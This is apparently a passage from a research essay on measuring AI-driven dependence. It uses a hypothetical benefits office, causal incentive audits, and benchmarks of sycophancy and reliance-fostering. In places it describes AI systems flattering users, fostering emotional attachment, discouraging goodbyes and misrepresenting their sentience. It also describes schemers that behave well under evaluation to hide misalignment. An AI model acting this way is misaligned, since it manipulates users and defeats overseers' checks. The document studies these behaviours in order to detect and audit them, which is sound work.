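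The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 supports her. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which comes close to describing the immediate-reward mechanism.

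Before the launch, the standard evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. After withdrawing the update, it promised to add a sycophancy evaluation. The company could have measured sycophancy before launch, whether or not the model had a hidden plan, if it had treated sycophancy as a reason not to launch.

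AuditBench provides more direct evidence. Two of its planted behaviours were flattery and a tendency to make users emotionally attached to the model. Both appeared in ordinary replies, and the investigator reliably identified them just by chatting with the model. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the investigator transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool whose default instructions mostly set up high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. This lowered the overall success rate slightly, to 30.9%. Investigators who read the transcript summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them spent those questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Yet Petri helped the investigator identify models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, a habit that matters for reliance. The investigator succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and in 17 without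 it.

Researchers have also found traces of sycophancy inside models. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gave a model about 950 situations involving social pressure under four instructions, three for different kinds of sycophancy and one neutral. The model's activations were nearly the same across instructions, with a similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The researchers could isolate the sycophantic part only by subtracting the neutral activations from the others in each situation. Without that comparison, an examiner would probably have seen nothing unusual. Because the researchers had instructed the model to be sycophantic, the experiment does not show that a habit learned in training would stand out as clearly.

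*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) reports preliminary work on models with up to 3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. In these models, the internal direction associated with sycophancy was most similar to the one for extraversion. A detector built on the sycophancy direction might therefore confuse flattery with friendliness.

The objection works best against dependence that grows from immediate reward. Training on user ratings changes the weights, so tests could find the resulting habit. Flattery is easy to catch because testers already regard it as a fault. The spreadsheet assistant's habit of finishing every formula is harder to catch because it looks like ordinary helpfulness. Testers would need to check for it specifically, for instance by seeing whether the assistant teaches when a user wants to learn, and some benchmarks of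 reliance-fostering behaviour now attempt this. Commercial testers have also started to look beyond scheming. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the testing company Gray Swan tracks 17 indicators, including dark patterns, which steer users towards choices they would not otherwise make.

Selection between versions leaves a trace too. Comparing successive releases could reveal that, say, warmth had increased each time, though not why.

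Even a better interpretability method would not detect dependence that comes from people adapting to a tool that works. If caseworkers lose their skills by relying on an agent whose weights are frozen, the method would find no change in the agent.

### Goals and dependence together

An entrenching goal and growing dependence can each exist without the other, so there are four possible situations. The table shows what each kind of monitor would find in each situation, assuming the outcome metric tracks how many people can still work unaided.

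| | Dependence growing | Dependence not growing |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenching goal present | Intent test: a warning, if the test detects the goal. Incentive audit: a reward for reliance, if training included one. Outcome metric: a decline, with no indication of its cause. | Intent test: a warning, if the test detects the goal. Incentive audit: possibly a reward that could have produced the goal. Outcome metric: no change. |
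| Entrenching goal absent | Intent test: a correct all-clear, or a disposition such as flattery if the testers look for one. Incentive audit: a reward for reliance, or nothing if people simply adapted. Outcome metric: a decline. | Intent test: a correct all-clear. Incentive audit: usually nothing, but possibly a reward for reliance that has had no effect yet. Outcome metric: no change. |

The benefits office belongs in the lower left. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) covers the upper left, where AI companies hand more of their own research to agents. It argues that this creates favourable conditions for misaligned action and also weakens human oversight. The people who should investigate a warning from an intent test would then no longer understand the research.

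An outcome metric alone could lead to the wrong remedy in that situation, because a scheming agent and a useful tool could produce the same decline. If the director responded by making everyone decide some claims by hand, a scheming agent would remain in the office with the same access.

The case in the upper right of the table is the main reason to keep testing for intent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies safety engineering methods to AI, describes a system that behaves well during evaluation and conceals its misalignment until conditions favour acting on it. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "deceptive alignment" for misalignment that is at least initially difficult to detect. While such a system waits, all 40 caseworkers could remain capable and every measure of reliance could look healthy.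 Outcome metrics can detect harm only after it has begun, whereas an intent test has some chance of finding the goal beforehand.

A scheming AI's plans might also have nothing to do with the caseworkers. If it aimed to gain access to other government systems, it could pursue this while the staff kept all their skills, and counting the people who can decide a claim unaided would not detect it.

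## Auditing training objectives for rewards on user reliance

The director of the benefits office could also ask her supplier whether anything in the agent's training rewarded it for making her staff more reliant on it. To answer, the supplier would need its training records and release decisions, but not a theory of the agent's goals. A shop that pays its salespeople by commission encourages pushy selling, even if the owner hates pushiness and every salesperson is polite. An incentive audit looks for a similar incentive in AI training by checking whether rewards are higher when users rely on the system more.

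### Incentives as paths in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to look for such rewards using a causal influence diagram. The diagram has a node for the system's decision, for each reward, and for anything else that matters, such as a user's opinions. An arrow means that changing the node at its tail can change the node at its head. Arrows into the decision mark what the system knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

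One of their examples is a recommender that chooses which posts to show and earns a reward for clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, and those opinions affect what the user clicks on:

$$\text{posts} \rightarrow \text{influenced opinions} \rightarrow \text{clicks}$$

The recommender can therefore gain clicks by changing the user's opinions, perhaps with posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. The recommender has no such incentive for the user's earlier opinions, which also affect clicks, because today's posts cannot change them.

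Their formal definition compares two expected rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,]$$

The right side is the total reward $U$ that the system can expect from an optimal policy $\pi^*$, given the information $\mathrm{pa}^D$ it has when it decides. The left side is the same expectation, except that the variable $X$ takes the value it would have had if the system had made some other decision $d$. If the two sides differ under every optimal policy, the system has an incentive to control $X$.

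Suppose the spreadsheet assistant earns a reward for each user who is still active after 30 days. Its best policy is to finish every formula, and 70% of users stay. Suppose also that if users received the same finished formulas but became only as reliant as people who had been taking lessons, 62% would stay. Reliance accounts for the difference of eight percentage points, so the reward gives the assistant an incentive to make users reliant.

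Nobody can run that experiment, but Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits an incentive on $X$ exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to a reward. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least one set of numbers that fits the arrows. An auditor can therefore rule out the incentive when there is no such path, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible, so somebody still has to measure it.

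It is sometimes easy to remove a system's incentive to change its user's preferences. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's mind gains nothing. But this approach can reinforce preferences that harm the user. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose reward is fixed to what its user approved of at the start. If the user initially endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

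### Three rewards for one assistant

The spreadsheet assistant could earn its reward in several ways. The table traces the path through reliance for three of them.

| Reward | Path through later reliance | Effect of more reliance on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| User's rating of one answer | None, because she rates the answer before her reliance changes | None |
| User still active after 30 days | answers → reliance → return | Raises it |
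| User's success at her next unaided attempt | answers → reliance → practice → success | Lowers it |

When the reward is the rating of a single answer, there is no incentive, by this criterion, to make the user reliant. Yet finished formulas still get better ratings than lessons, and they leave her less able to write her own. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects from their definition. Even a change that occurs under every optimal policy doesn't count as an incentive if it does nothing for the reward. This makes sense if the worry is that a system will use people as a means, but when nobody planned the dependence, the side effect is often the whole problem. An auditor should therefore also look for forks, where the same choice raises the reward along one arrow and reliance along another.

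Even a single rating can depend on how an answer changes the user's state of mind. A flattering answer can improve her opinion of her own work, and she may then rate the answer more highly. The audit would record this as an incentive to flatter, although it finds no incentive to influence her later reliance.

In the diagram, one path to the 30-day reward runs through reliance and another through usefulness, since people also come back to a tool that works. The diagram can't show which is stronger, a limit that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Some evidence suggests that a reward for continued use might also favour romantic messages and chatbots' false claims about their own sentience. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of a group that included many heavy users. It found that the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice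 as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people who are already deeply attached may both talk longer and attract such messages. Still, a developer who rewards long conversations should check whether training is making these messages more common.

Rewarding unaided success also creates a path through reliance, but the assistant earns more reward by keeping reliance low. The criterion ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, so the auditor has to add a plus or minus sign to each arrow. If users choose what to attempt, the assistant can also raise their success rate by steering them towards easy formulas. The developer could prevent this by setting the tasks, but persuading customers to sit regular tests would be expensive.

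*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a loop in which time spent with a chatbot increases emotional reliance, which in turn increases time spent. The diagram can't contain a loop, so the auditor has to draw separate nodes for each period, with reliance in March affecting use in April. The separate nodes also show how the spreadsheet user's lost skills affect her later ratings, an effect that can't be seen in a single conversation.

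### An audit in practice

An auditor could begin by listing every signal that influenced which model customers received. The list should include user ratings, retention figures, the examples used to train any reward model, and A/B tests, in which different groups of users try different versions and the developer keeps the better one. A/B tests matter even if their results are never used in training, because Krueger and colleagues' unit tests showed that this kind of selection can favour effects that the training itself ignores.

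It also helps to record why the developer chose each signal. A diagram would make Meta's reward for "Love" reactions look short-sighted, and would not show that Han and colleagues chose it partly because it was linked to retention.

The auditor then traces each signal through the diagram, marks the paths, forks and signs, and notes which arrows are guesses. A rating of formulas might have a fork, and a retention target might have a path with a plus sign. A check that the formula gives the right result might have neither, apart from the ordinary tendency of people to rely on formulas that work.

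A signal that looks suspect in the diagram may not change a real model's behaviour, because the model may not be optimal and may never have found the strategy that the diagram allows. The developer therefore trains two models that differ only in whether their training used the signal, and gives both the same tests. Suppose each receives 1,000 requests from simulated users who say they want to learn. The model trained with the retention signal hands over a finished formula 800 times, and the other does so 600 times. If repeated training runs give a similar gap, the developer can conclude that the signal makes the assistant less likely to teach, whatever either model represents internally.

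### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o update illustrates a complication in that comparison. It combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. OpenAI's early view was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, and that the new reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings likely contributed.

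Testing changes one at a time on an old model can miss a fault that appears only when they are combined. A better test starts with all the changes and leaves out one at a time. If sycophancy drops when the developer removes the thumbs ratings, the ratings contributed to it, even if they were harmless alone. Three changes require three extra training runs, which is fewer than testing every combination but still expensive for a large model.

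Another weakness of OpenAI's trial with a small group of users was that the company judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It had just trained the model on thumbs ratings, so a favourable response from users was weak evidence that anything else had improved. OpenAI itself concluded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. In hands-on testing, the expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some of them were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

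The company completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday night it was changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also changed its procedures so that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch even when ratings looked good. Hands-on testing would carry more weight, and some users would be able to volunteer for an earlier trial phase.

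OpenAI's promise in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* to revise how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" should itself be audited. The change should reduce the reward for flattery that people soon tire of. But satisfaction after several months depends partly on how the user has changed in that time, so increasing a user's reliance may now raise the reward, where previously reliance was only a side effect of rewarded behaviour. Carroll and colleagues showed that, under fairly weak conditions, maximising rewards as the person judges them at each moment always creates incentives to influence that person once the horizon is long enough. Whether OpenAI's revision creates such incentives depends on how it measures satisfaction and what else it rewards.

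### Behavioural tests

To compare models trained with and without a signal, the auditor needs a test that is sensitive to behaviour that fosters reliance. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) provides one, using 3,000 simulated requests, 500 for each of six behaviours. GPT-4.1 wrote and filtered the requests, and OpenAI's o3 scored the replies of 25 models.

The behaviour closest to the spreadsheet problem is called Encourage Learning. A simulated user, usually a student, asks for guidance on a problem but asks not to be told the answer. Each reply starts with ten points and loses seven for giving the final answer, four for asking no guiding questions, and further points for other faults, with a minimum score of zero. The average score was 33.5%. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 62.0%, and GPT-5 scored 42.9%. A typical reply explained the procedure in detail and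 then gave the answer.

Encourage Learning is a somewhat easy test of teaching because the user has asked to be taught. A model could score well on it and still never offer to teach anyone who hadn't asked. The spreadsheet user, for example, asks only for a formula, and a model that gives her one is doing what she wants.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether a model keeps its distance when a user proposes a close personal or professional relationship. Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored between 89% and 94%, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 12.7%. Sturgeon and colleagues can't say why, since they don't have access to the relevant development decisions. They suggest developers may have incentives to stop building models that refuse such relationships. An internal audit could check this by comparing the training signals for the two generations.

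The scoring is reasonably stable but far from exact. In a study with 468 people, o3's scores agreed moderately well with the average human score, at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual people's scores agreed less well with the average of the others, at 0.32. All the tests are single requests in English, and the newest models covered date from 2025. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers against using the scores as a target.

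Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested 14 models on 660 prompts written to provoke manipulative behaviour. One of their six categories is user retention, which they define as trying to foster a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what the chatbot is. Three language models judged the replies. Retention behaviour appeared in an average of 77% of the conversations testing for it, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Those models are several generations old and the prompts invited the behaviour, so the figures do not show how often current models do this in ordinary use. Kran and colleagues also did not measure whether users returned.

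*CoMPASS*, a more recent benchmark by Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), follows conversations over several turns. Claude Sonnet 4 plays four users who open with ordinary requests, such as help with homework. In some conversations the user grows steadily more dependent on the chatbot, handing over decisions and replacing friends with it. In others the user treats it as human, expresses attachment to it, or shows all three behaviours. In control conversations the user shows none of them. The study tested eight models that were free to use in April 2026, in 800 conversations of up to 12 turns. Two judges scored each reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively reinforcing the behaviour.

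Based on scores from the main judge, also Claude Sonnet 4, six of the eight models gave significantly more dependence-reinforcing replies to the dependent user than to the control user. The exceptions were the two Claude models. One Grok model told the user, "Yes, come to me first". Average scores across all conditions ranged from 0.139 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.987 for an older fast version of Grok.

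The other judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order, but its highest average was only 2.4 times its lowest, compared with 7.1 times under the main judge. Across 24 planned comparisons between an escalating user and the control, the judges disagreed 10 times about whether there was a significant increase. In seven of those 10, they also disagreed about whether the score had gone up or down. Most of the disagreement came from the bottom of the scale. The main judge scored 52.4% of replies at 0, while GPT-5.2 scored only 8.9% at 0. Agreement between the judges was also rather low on two of the three ratings that make up the dependence score. An auditor comparing two versions of one model needs more than one judge, because the difference will usually be smaller than the one between Claude and Grok.

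Models from the same company scored similarly, whatever their size. Singh, Keavney and colleagues infer that post-training, the refinement that follows a model's initial training on text, matters more than scale. This inference supports auditing the rewards used in post-training, but it doesn't show which reward is responsible for the scores.

An auditor could run a narrower test on goodbyes, because the user has just said she wants to leave. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study of people's use of chatbots for mental health support, quotes a participant who drifted away from character chatbots after learning about "manipulation in goodbyes". Another complained that every chat ended with a series of questions. Interviews can't establish how common this is, but an auditor could find out by saying goodbye to each version of a companion app a thousand times and counting the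 replies that ask another question or plead with the user to stay. The result may depend heavily on the reward signal. Meta's chatbot, rewarded for hearts, began saying goodbye too often, whereas a reward for longer sessions would encourage a chatbot to keep people talking.

### Developers' tests of emotional reliance

Some developers now run tests of this kind. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) accompanied an update to ChatGPT's default model, prepared with more than 170 mental health experts. For the update, OpenAI created an evaluation called Emotional Reliance, in which another model checks whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. Compliance rose from 50% to 97%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*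 reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

The 97% measures performance on conversations chosen to be difficult. OpenAI writes in its GPT-5.1 system card that they are typically very long and that earlier models have already behaved badly in them. It also reports early measurements from live use, which can show how common a problem is and whether users' behaviour is changing. A developer needs both kinds of measurement, because a model could improve on the hard cases while more ordinary users became attached to it.

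OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships, whatever the user's age. On tests for users under 18, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, although its largest gains were in other categories. The card warns against comparing its scores with those in older cards, because the policies, graders and test conversations change. The 97% from 2025 therefore can't be used as the start of a trend.

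These evaluations all concern emotional reliance. An assistant could pass every one of them while writing every formula the spreadsheet user needs, because she has no feelings about it. The same is true of an assistant whose drafts a caseworker approves unread. Encourage Learning is the closer test of practical reliance, though it covers only people who ask to learn.

### Where audits fall short

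Everitt and colleagues point out that an auditor must know the causal relationships to draw the diagram, and that these often follow from the developer's design. The design is less informative when the reward comes from a reward model. The code may show only that the reward is the model's score, while any preference the model has for finished work over teaching is encoded in its weights. An auditor could test for this preference with matched pairs of answers, say 500 in which one version finishes the formula and the other explains it equally well. If the finished version nearly always scores higher, training rewards finished work over teaching, regardless of the documented objective.

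Outsiders rarely have enough access to audit a training objective. Kran and colleagues couldn't systematically test commercial chatbots with their private system prompts. OpenAI published an unusually candid account of its GPT-4o update, but only after the update had failed in public, and even that account names the new rating signal without giving its weight. The benefits office might learn more by making disclosure a condition of its contract, but a small customer has little leverage over a large supplier.

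Retention is also hard to interpret, because good help brings people back. Suppose that removing a retention signal lowers the number of users still active after 30 days from 700 in every 1,000 to 640. The 60 who left might have escaped an unhealthy habit or lost a useful tool. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a user's immediate evaluation from her considered judgement later, and stresses that continued use alone does not establish benefit. It calls growth in engagement "extractive" when that considered judgement does not improve with it. The framework is a proposal, with a preliminary account of one person's use of a prototype, but auditors can use the distinction to decide what data to collect. Besides measuring the return rate, the developer should later ask users of both versions whether the assistant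 has been good for them, and test what they can do without it. The later judgement isn't perfect evidence either, since the assistant may have influenced it.

Suppose the benefits office's supplier rewards the agent only when independent experts find a draft correct, and ignores whether caseworkers accept the drafts or customers renew. The reward then doesn't depend on how much people rely on the agent. But the caseworkers may still lose their skills, and Huang and Vishnoi's model suggests that this becomes more likely as the agent gets more accurate. A rival supplier whose agent is less accurate but harder to give up may keep more of its customers, and its product could come to dominate the market even if it had trained its agent on the same reward.

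## When dependence on AI is a warning sign and when it is harmless

Most people would need electricity to keep food cold, antibiotics to recover from a serious infection and an accountant to file a company's accounts, yet few think they have lost control of their lives. They gave up abilities they no longer needed and got time, health and better accounts in return. Why, then, should anyone worry if a benefits office hands its claims to a good AI agent? A monitor that counts lost skills would presumably raise the alarm about harmless kinds of dependence too.

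Electricity even fits the definition of entrenchment. A government may have the legal power to close the national grid, but in practice it cannot, because hospitals and water pumps would stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the same comparison to warn that shutting off AI infrastructure could become too disruptive. If electricity can illustrate both harmless and dangerous dependence, the disruption a shutdown would cause is not enough to tell them apart. *I started with a workplace question*, a forum post about a survey of workers, leaves open whether relying on AI for thinking is an early sign of disempowerment or will resolve as earlier adaptations to technology did. Its data are self-reports, which cannot settle the question.

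*Reframing AI Loss of Control* helps explain the harmless cases. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose control at a low level while keeping it at a higher one. A truck driver did not design his brakes, but he can check them, use them and report faults to maintenance, and he still delivers the parcels. In the benefits office, deciding a claim is the low-level task and paying the right people is the higher goal. The objection succeeds if the office can lose the ability to decide claims and still be able to pay the right people.

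### Noticing and correcting failures

Everybody knows when a power grid fails. On 28 April 2025, a voltage collapse left nearly 60 million people in Spain and Portugal without electricity, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). The Portugal News (2026) reports that Portugal's grid recovered fully in 12 hours and Spain's in 16. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a panel of 49 experts investigated, with chairs from two unaffected grid operators. The panel traced the collapse to many interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control, and recommended changes. People could barely manage a day without the grid, but they had institutions that could work out why it failed.

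The blackout was much easier to notice than to explain. UKERC stresses that too much renewable energy was not the cause, though some commentators suggested it was. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, investigators could not fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the collapse because the grid had too few measuring units.

A client who cannot read a translated contract may not notice a mistranslated clause for years, until the parties dispute it. Hiring a translator is still fairly safe, because the client can pay a second translator to check the translation. Someone independent has to be able to notice failures, but it need not be the person who depends on the service.

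A benefits office that waits for complaints will probably hear about wrongful refusals, but it would miss most overpayments because claimants who are wrongly paid probably won't complain. Even when people notice an error, they may not have the power to correct it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* mentions cases in the Netherlands in which AI wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud. Applicants who knew they had done nothing wrong could recognise the error immediately, but they could not change the system.

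The ability to correct a system can make up for deep dependence on it and for not understanding how it works. A patient with a pacemaker cannot judge its electronics, and switching it off might kill her. But a clinic can read its records and adjust its settings from outside her body while it keeps running, so her dependence on it is not much of a reason to worry.

Correction also requires people willing to act. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes controllers who recognise that a system should go offline but leave it running. They may need the revenue or the service, face pressure from powerful investors, or have staked their reputations on the project.

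An AI agent that is better than every caseworker is the hardest case, since it is unclear who could correct it. Suppose every decision is a yes or a no, the agent gets 2% of its 10,000 monthly claims wrong, a practised caseworker would get 5% wrong, and their mistakes are independent. If caseworkers decided every claim again as a check, they would disagree with the agent on 680. The agent would be right about 490 of those and wrong about 190. Overruling it every time would raise errors from 200 a month to 500. But a senior official or a tribunal could review the 680 disputed claims, which would include 190 of the agent's 200 errors.

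People can therefore help correct a system that outperforms them, provided they make different mistakes and somebody can settle the disagreements. In month 24, the five remaining caseworkers could check 1,250 claims and would expect to disagree with about 24 of the 25 errors the agent made in them. That would give the office a rough idea of how often the agent fails, but the errors in the other 8,750 claims would go uncorrected. If new caseworkers learned the job by reading the agent's drafts, they might start to make the same mistakes and would then no longer disagree with the agent's errors.

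### Substitutes and bargaining power

Someone who is unhappy with her accountant can hire another. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, made such alternatives part of a general theory of power. On his account, one party depends on another more if it cares more about what the other provides, and less if it can easily get the same thing elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere counts too. He concluded that "power resides implicitly in the other's dependency", which he wrote as

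$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}$$

The power of $a$ over $b$ equals the dependence of $b$ on $a$.

Whether substitutes exist is not enough to tell harmless dependence from worrying dependence. The pacemaker patient has no ready substitute, and most households have none for the grid. A market full of rival products may also offer less choice than it appears to. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), which applies Emerson's theory to AI systems that remember their users, considers users who cannot take that memory to another provider. If they leave, they lose a record of their routines and circumstances as well as the service. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a fallback must be sufficiently independent of the failure it is meant to cover. A second agent that runs on the same model might fail on the same claims.

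Dependence is less of a concern when it is mutual. An electricity company needs its customers' payments, and voters can change the rules it operates under. The benefits office is in a weaker position if it needs the supplier for all its decisions while the supplier has 1,000 other customers. Even if the agent has no entrenching goal, and so makes no demands of its own, the supplier can make demands when the contract comes up for renewal.

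Emerson identified four changes that would make such a relationship more equal. The office could reduce its need for the service, perhaps by simplifying the rules so that claims take less work. It could find an alternative, such as a second supplier or its own staff. It could make itself more valuable to the supplier, for instance by serving as its public showcase. Or it could negotiate jointly with other offices, which would leave the supplier with fewer other customers. All four would help against a supplier who exploits the office's dependence, but they would help much less if the supplier were honest and the agent made errors that neither the supplier nor the office noticed.

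### Changes with each update

An AI agent can behave differently after each update, whereas an antibiotic contains the same compound from year to year, although bacteria may become resistant to it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that new tools or instructions can also change what a deployed system can do, so evidence from one configuration may not answer important questions about another.

Grid engineers have a similar problem on a slower timescale. Black-start tests check whether equipment can restart a dead grid. After the Iberian blackout, Digital Substation described mandatory black-start tests as critical and gave the interval as every three years, or after significant changes to voltage regulation or protection systems. An office that tested its manual procedure every three years, while its supplier updated the AI agent monthly, would go through 36 updates between tests.

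An update can also widen an agent's permissions, the actions it is authorized to take. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists permissions and how critical the surrounding systems are among the factors that affect the risk of losing control. If the agent could only draft decisions in March but can send payments in April, the same error could do more damage, even though staff use the agent as they did before.

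But suppliers also use updates to correct faults. An agent that was never updated might keep applying last year's income limits, and the caseworkers would still lose their skills. Frequent updates are dangerous mainly when the office cannot test a new version, refuse it or return to the old one.

### Would people push back?

A system that can be corrected will stay uncorrected if nobody objects to it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out much of how societies respond to technology. He concentrates on two accounts, one by Kulveit and colleagues, and finds that both include feedback loops that make the danger worse but none that hold it back.

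Jedlička argues that people act on their interpretation of a technology, not simply on its objective effects. Customers who believe a sound bank is about to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. People also organise. The Luddites broke power looms, and unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI. Others may organise to defend AI because their livelihoods depend on it. Some users may resist a system they feel limits their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. Early choices can lock in a path, as an 1846 Act of Parliament did for the gauge of British railways. The United States, the European Union and China have such different institutions that Jedlička doubts they would all follow one path to a "global and permanent" loss of influence.

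Defenders of the gradual scenarios can supply some of these steps, and a few strengthen the case. Lock-in helps explain why a choice becomes hard to reverse, since sunk costs and office routines build up around it. A bloc of people whose income depends on AI would protect it politically without any AI system having to seek that protection. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

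Organised resistance is a harder objection for Kulveit and colleagues to answer. Jedlička reads them as assuming that AI-enhanced security forces would prevent a revolution, which is a lot to assume about every country. They also need to explain why states with different institutions would reach the same outcome. Competition between states might be the reason, but that would need its own evidence.

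The critique does not show that the gradual scenarios are wrong. Jedlička presents it as a way to widen the range of possible futures, not as a complete predictive model, and he leaves it to later research to establish when each mechanism would become decisive. He also warns against survivorship bias, because societies that escaped earlier technological traps may be less lucky with systems more intelligent than they are. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them. In the benefits office, the timing would matter a great deal, because about 35 caseworkers would be able to take over if a campaign to remove the agent came in month 3, but only five would in month 24.

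### Adoption and other signs

Adoption figures are fairly easy to collect, but they do not show whether people could still take over from the AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, similarly argues that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered, and many would welcome the extra work it did. The post suggests reading adoption figures alongside other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI this way.

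It also proposes more direct signs that people may be losing power, such as becoming less able to predict important features of a system's behaviour. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than one who prompts an image generator and picks from the results, which is closer to curating. This test works reasonably well for the pacemaker, since the patient can predict a steady pulse without understanding the circuits. Expecting the director to predict every decision the benefits agent makes would be too strict, but she should be able to predict that it will reject claims above the income limit.

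Another sign is that people report feeling disempowered. Such reports are easy to collect, but they partly reflect how much people use AI. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults associated AI dependence with habitual use, efficiency and delegation, as well as with losing abilities and confidence. Someone who uses a chatbot every day but could easily stop might therefore call herself dependent, while a caseworker who has never had to work without an AI agent might not call himself dependent because he doesn't know how badly he would do without it.

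The post's remaining warning sign is rubber-stamping, when people approve an AI system's decisions without really judging them. The post suggests testing for this by sending overseers examples they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. A commenter replies that this test would miss institutional failures. Staff might correctly identify an error, but the organisation might still respond slowly, or not at all because it fears liability.

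A more formal approach would measure people's power by, roughly, how many different goals they could achieve from their current position. According to the post, this may be a poor target for an AI system to maximise. For example, if an AI gave someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons, that person would not gain much power.

### A criterion for judging measures

Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people can in practice reverse a decision to delegate, not just whether they have a nominal right to. They list six factors that affect the capacity to intervene: whether people can locate the relevant process, observe its behaviour, exercise real authority over it and isolate its components, how much depends on the system, and whether an independent fallback exists. They give no scale or weights, so the list cannot produce a score. It does suggest checking whether any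 proposed measure tracks the ability to correct or stop the system, or only the system's popularity.

Being able to correct a system can make up for being unable to stop using it, and vice versa, up to a point. A clinic can correct a pacemaker that its patient cannot do without, and a client who cannot correct a translator's sentences can still dismiss the translator. An office that can correct its AI agent but cannot stop using it is still at risk if the supplier goes bankrupt, or if the agent turns out to be scheming and evades correction.

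Three offices show how the criterion works. Offices A and B each receive 10,000 claims a month and give all of them to an agent. Office A has 20 practised caseworkers who regularly check a sample of the agent's decisions, and the office can refuse updates to the agent. Office B has no such caseworkers and cannot refuse updates. Adoption is 100% in both, so it doesn't distinguish them. Office C gives its agent only 30% of its claims, but these are the complicated ones that nobody on the staff can decide any more. C has the lowest adoption and so looks the least dependent of the three, yet without the agent those claims would go undecided. Office A, by contrast, could switch its agent off and still decide half of its claims while it hired more staff.

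## Measuring reliance: use, overreliance and loss of unaided ability

Offices A and B had the same rate of adoption, which is the share of people or organisations that use a system at all. Three other measures would help to distinguish them: the share of tasks people delegate, the share of the system's wrong outputs they accept, and how well they perform after the system is taken away. Roughly, each is harder to measure than the one before but gives more evidence of whether people could correct the system or do without it.

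### Use and delegation

Adoption is most useful as a measure early on, when a monitor wants to know where AI is being used. Once every caseworker in the benefits office uses the agent, adoption cannot rise any further.

The share of tasks that staff delegate can keep changing for months. Suppose the caseworkers hand over 60% of claims in the first month and 90% by the sixth. The rise gives the director a reason to look more closely, especially if the newly delegated claims are the hard ones, because her staff then lose the practice they were still getting on them. But she can't tell from the share what her staff could do without the agent.

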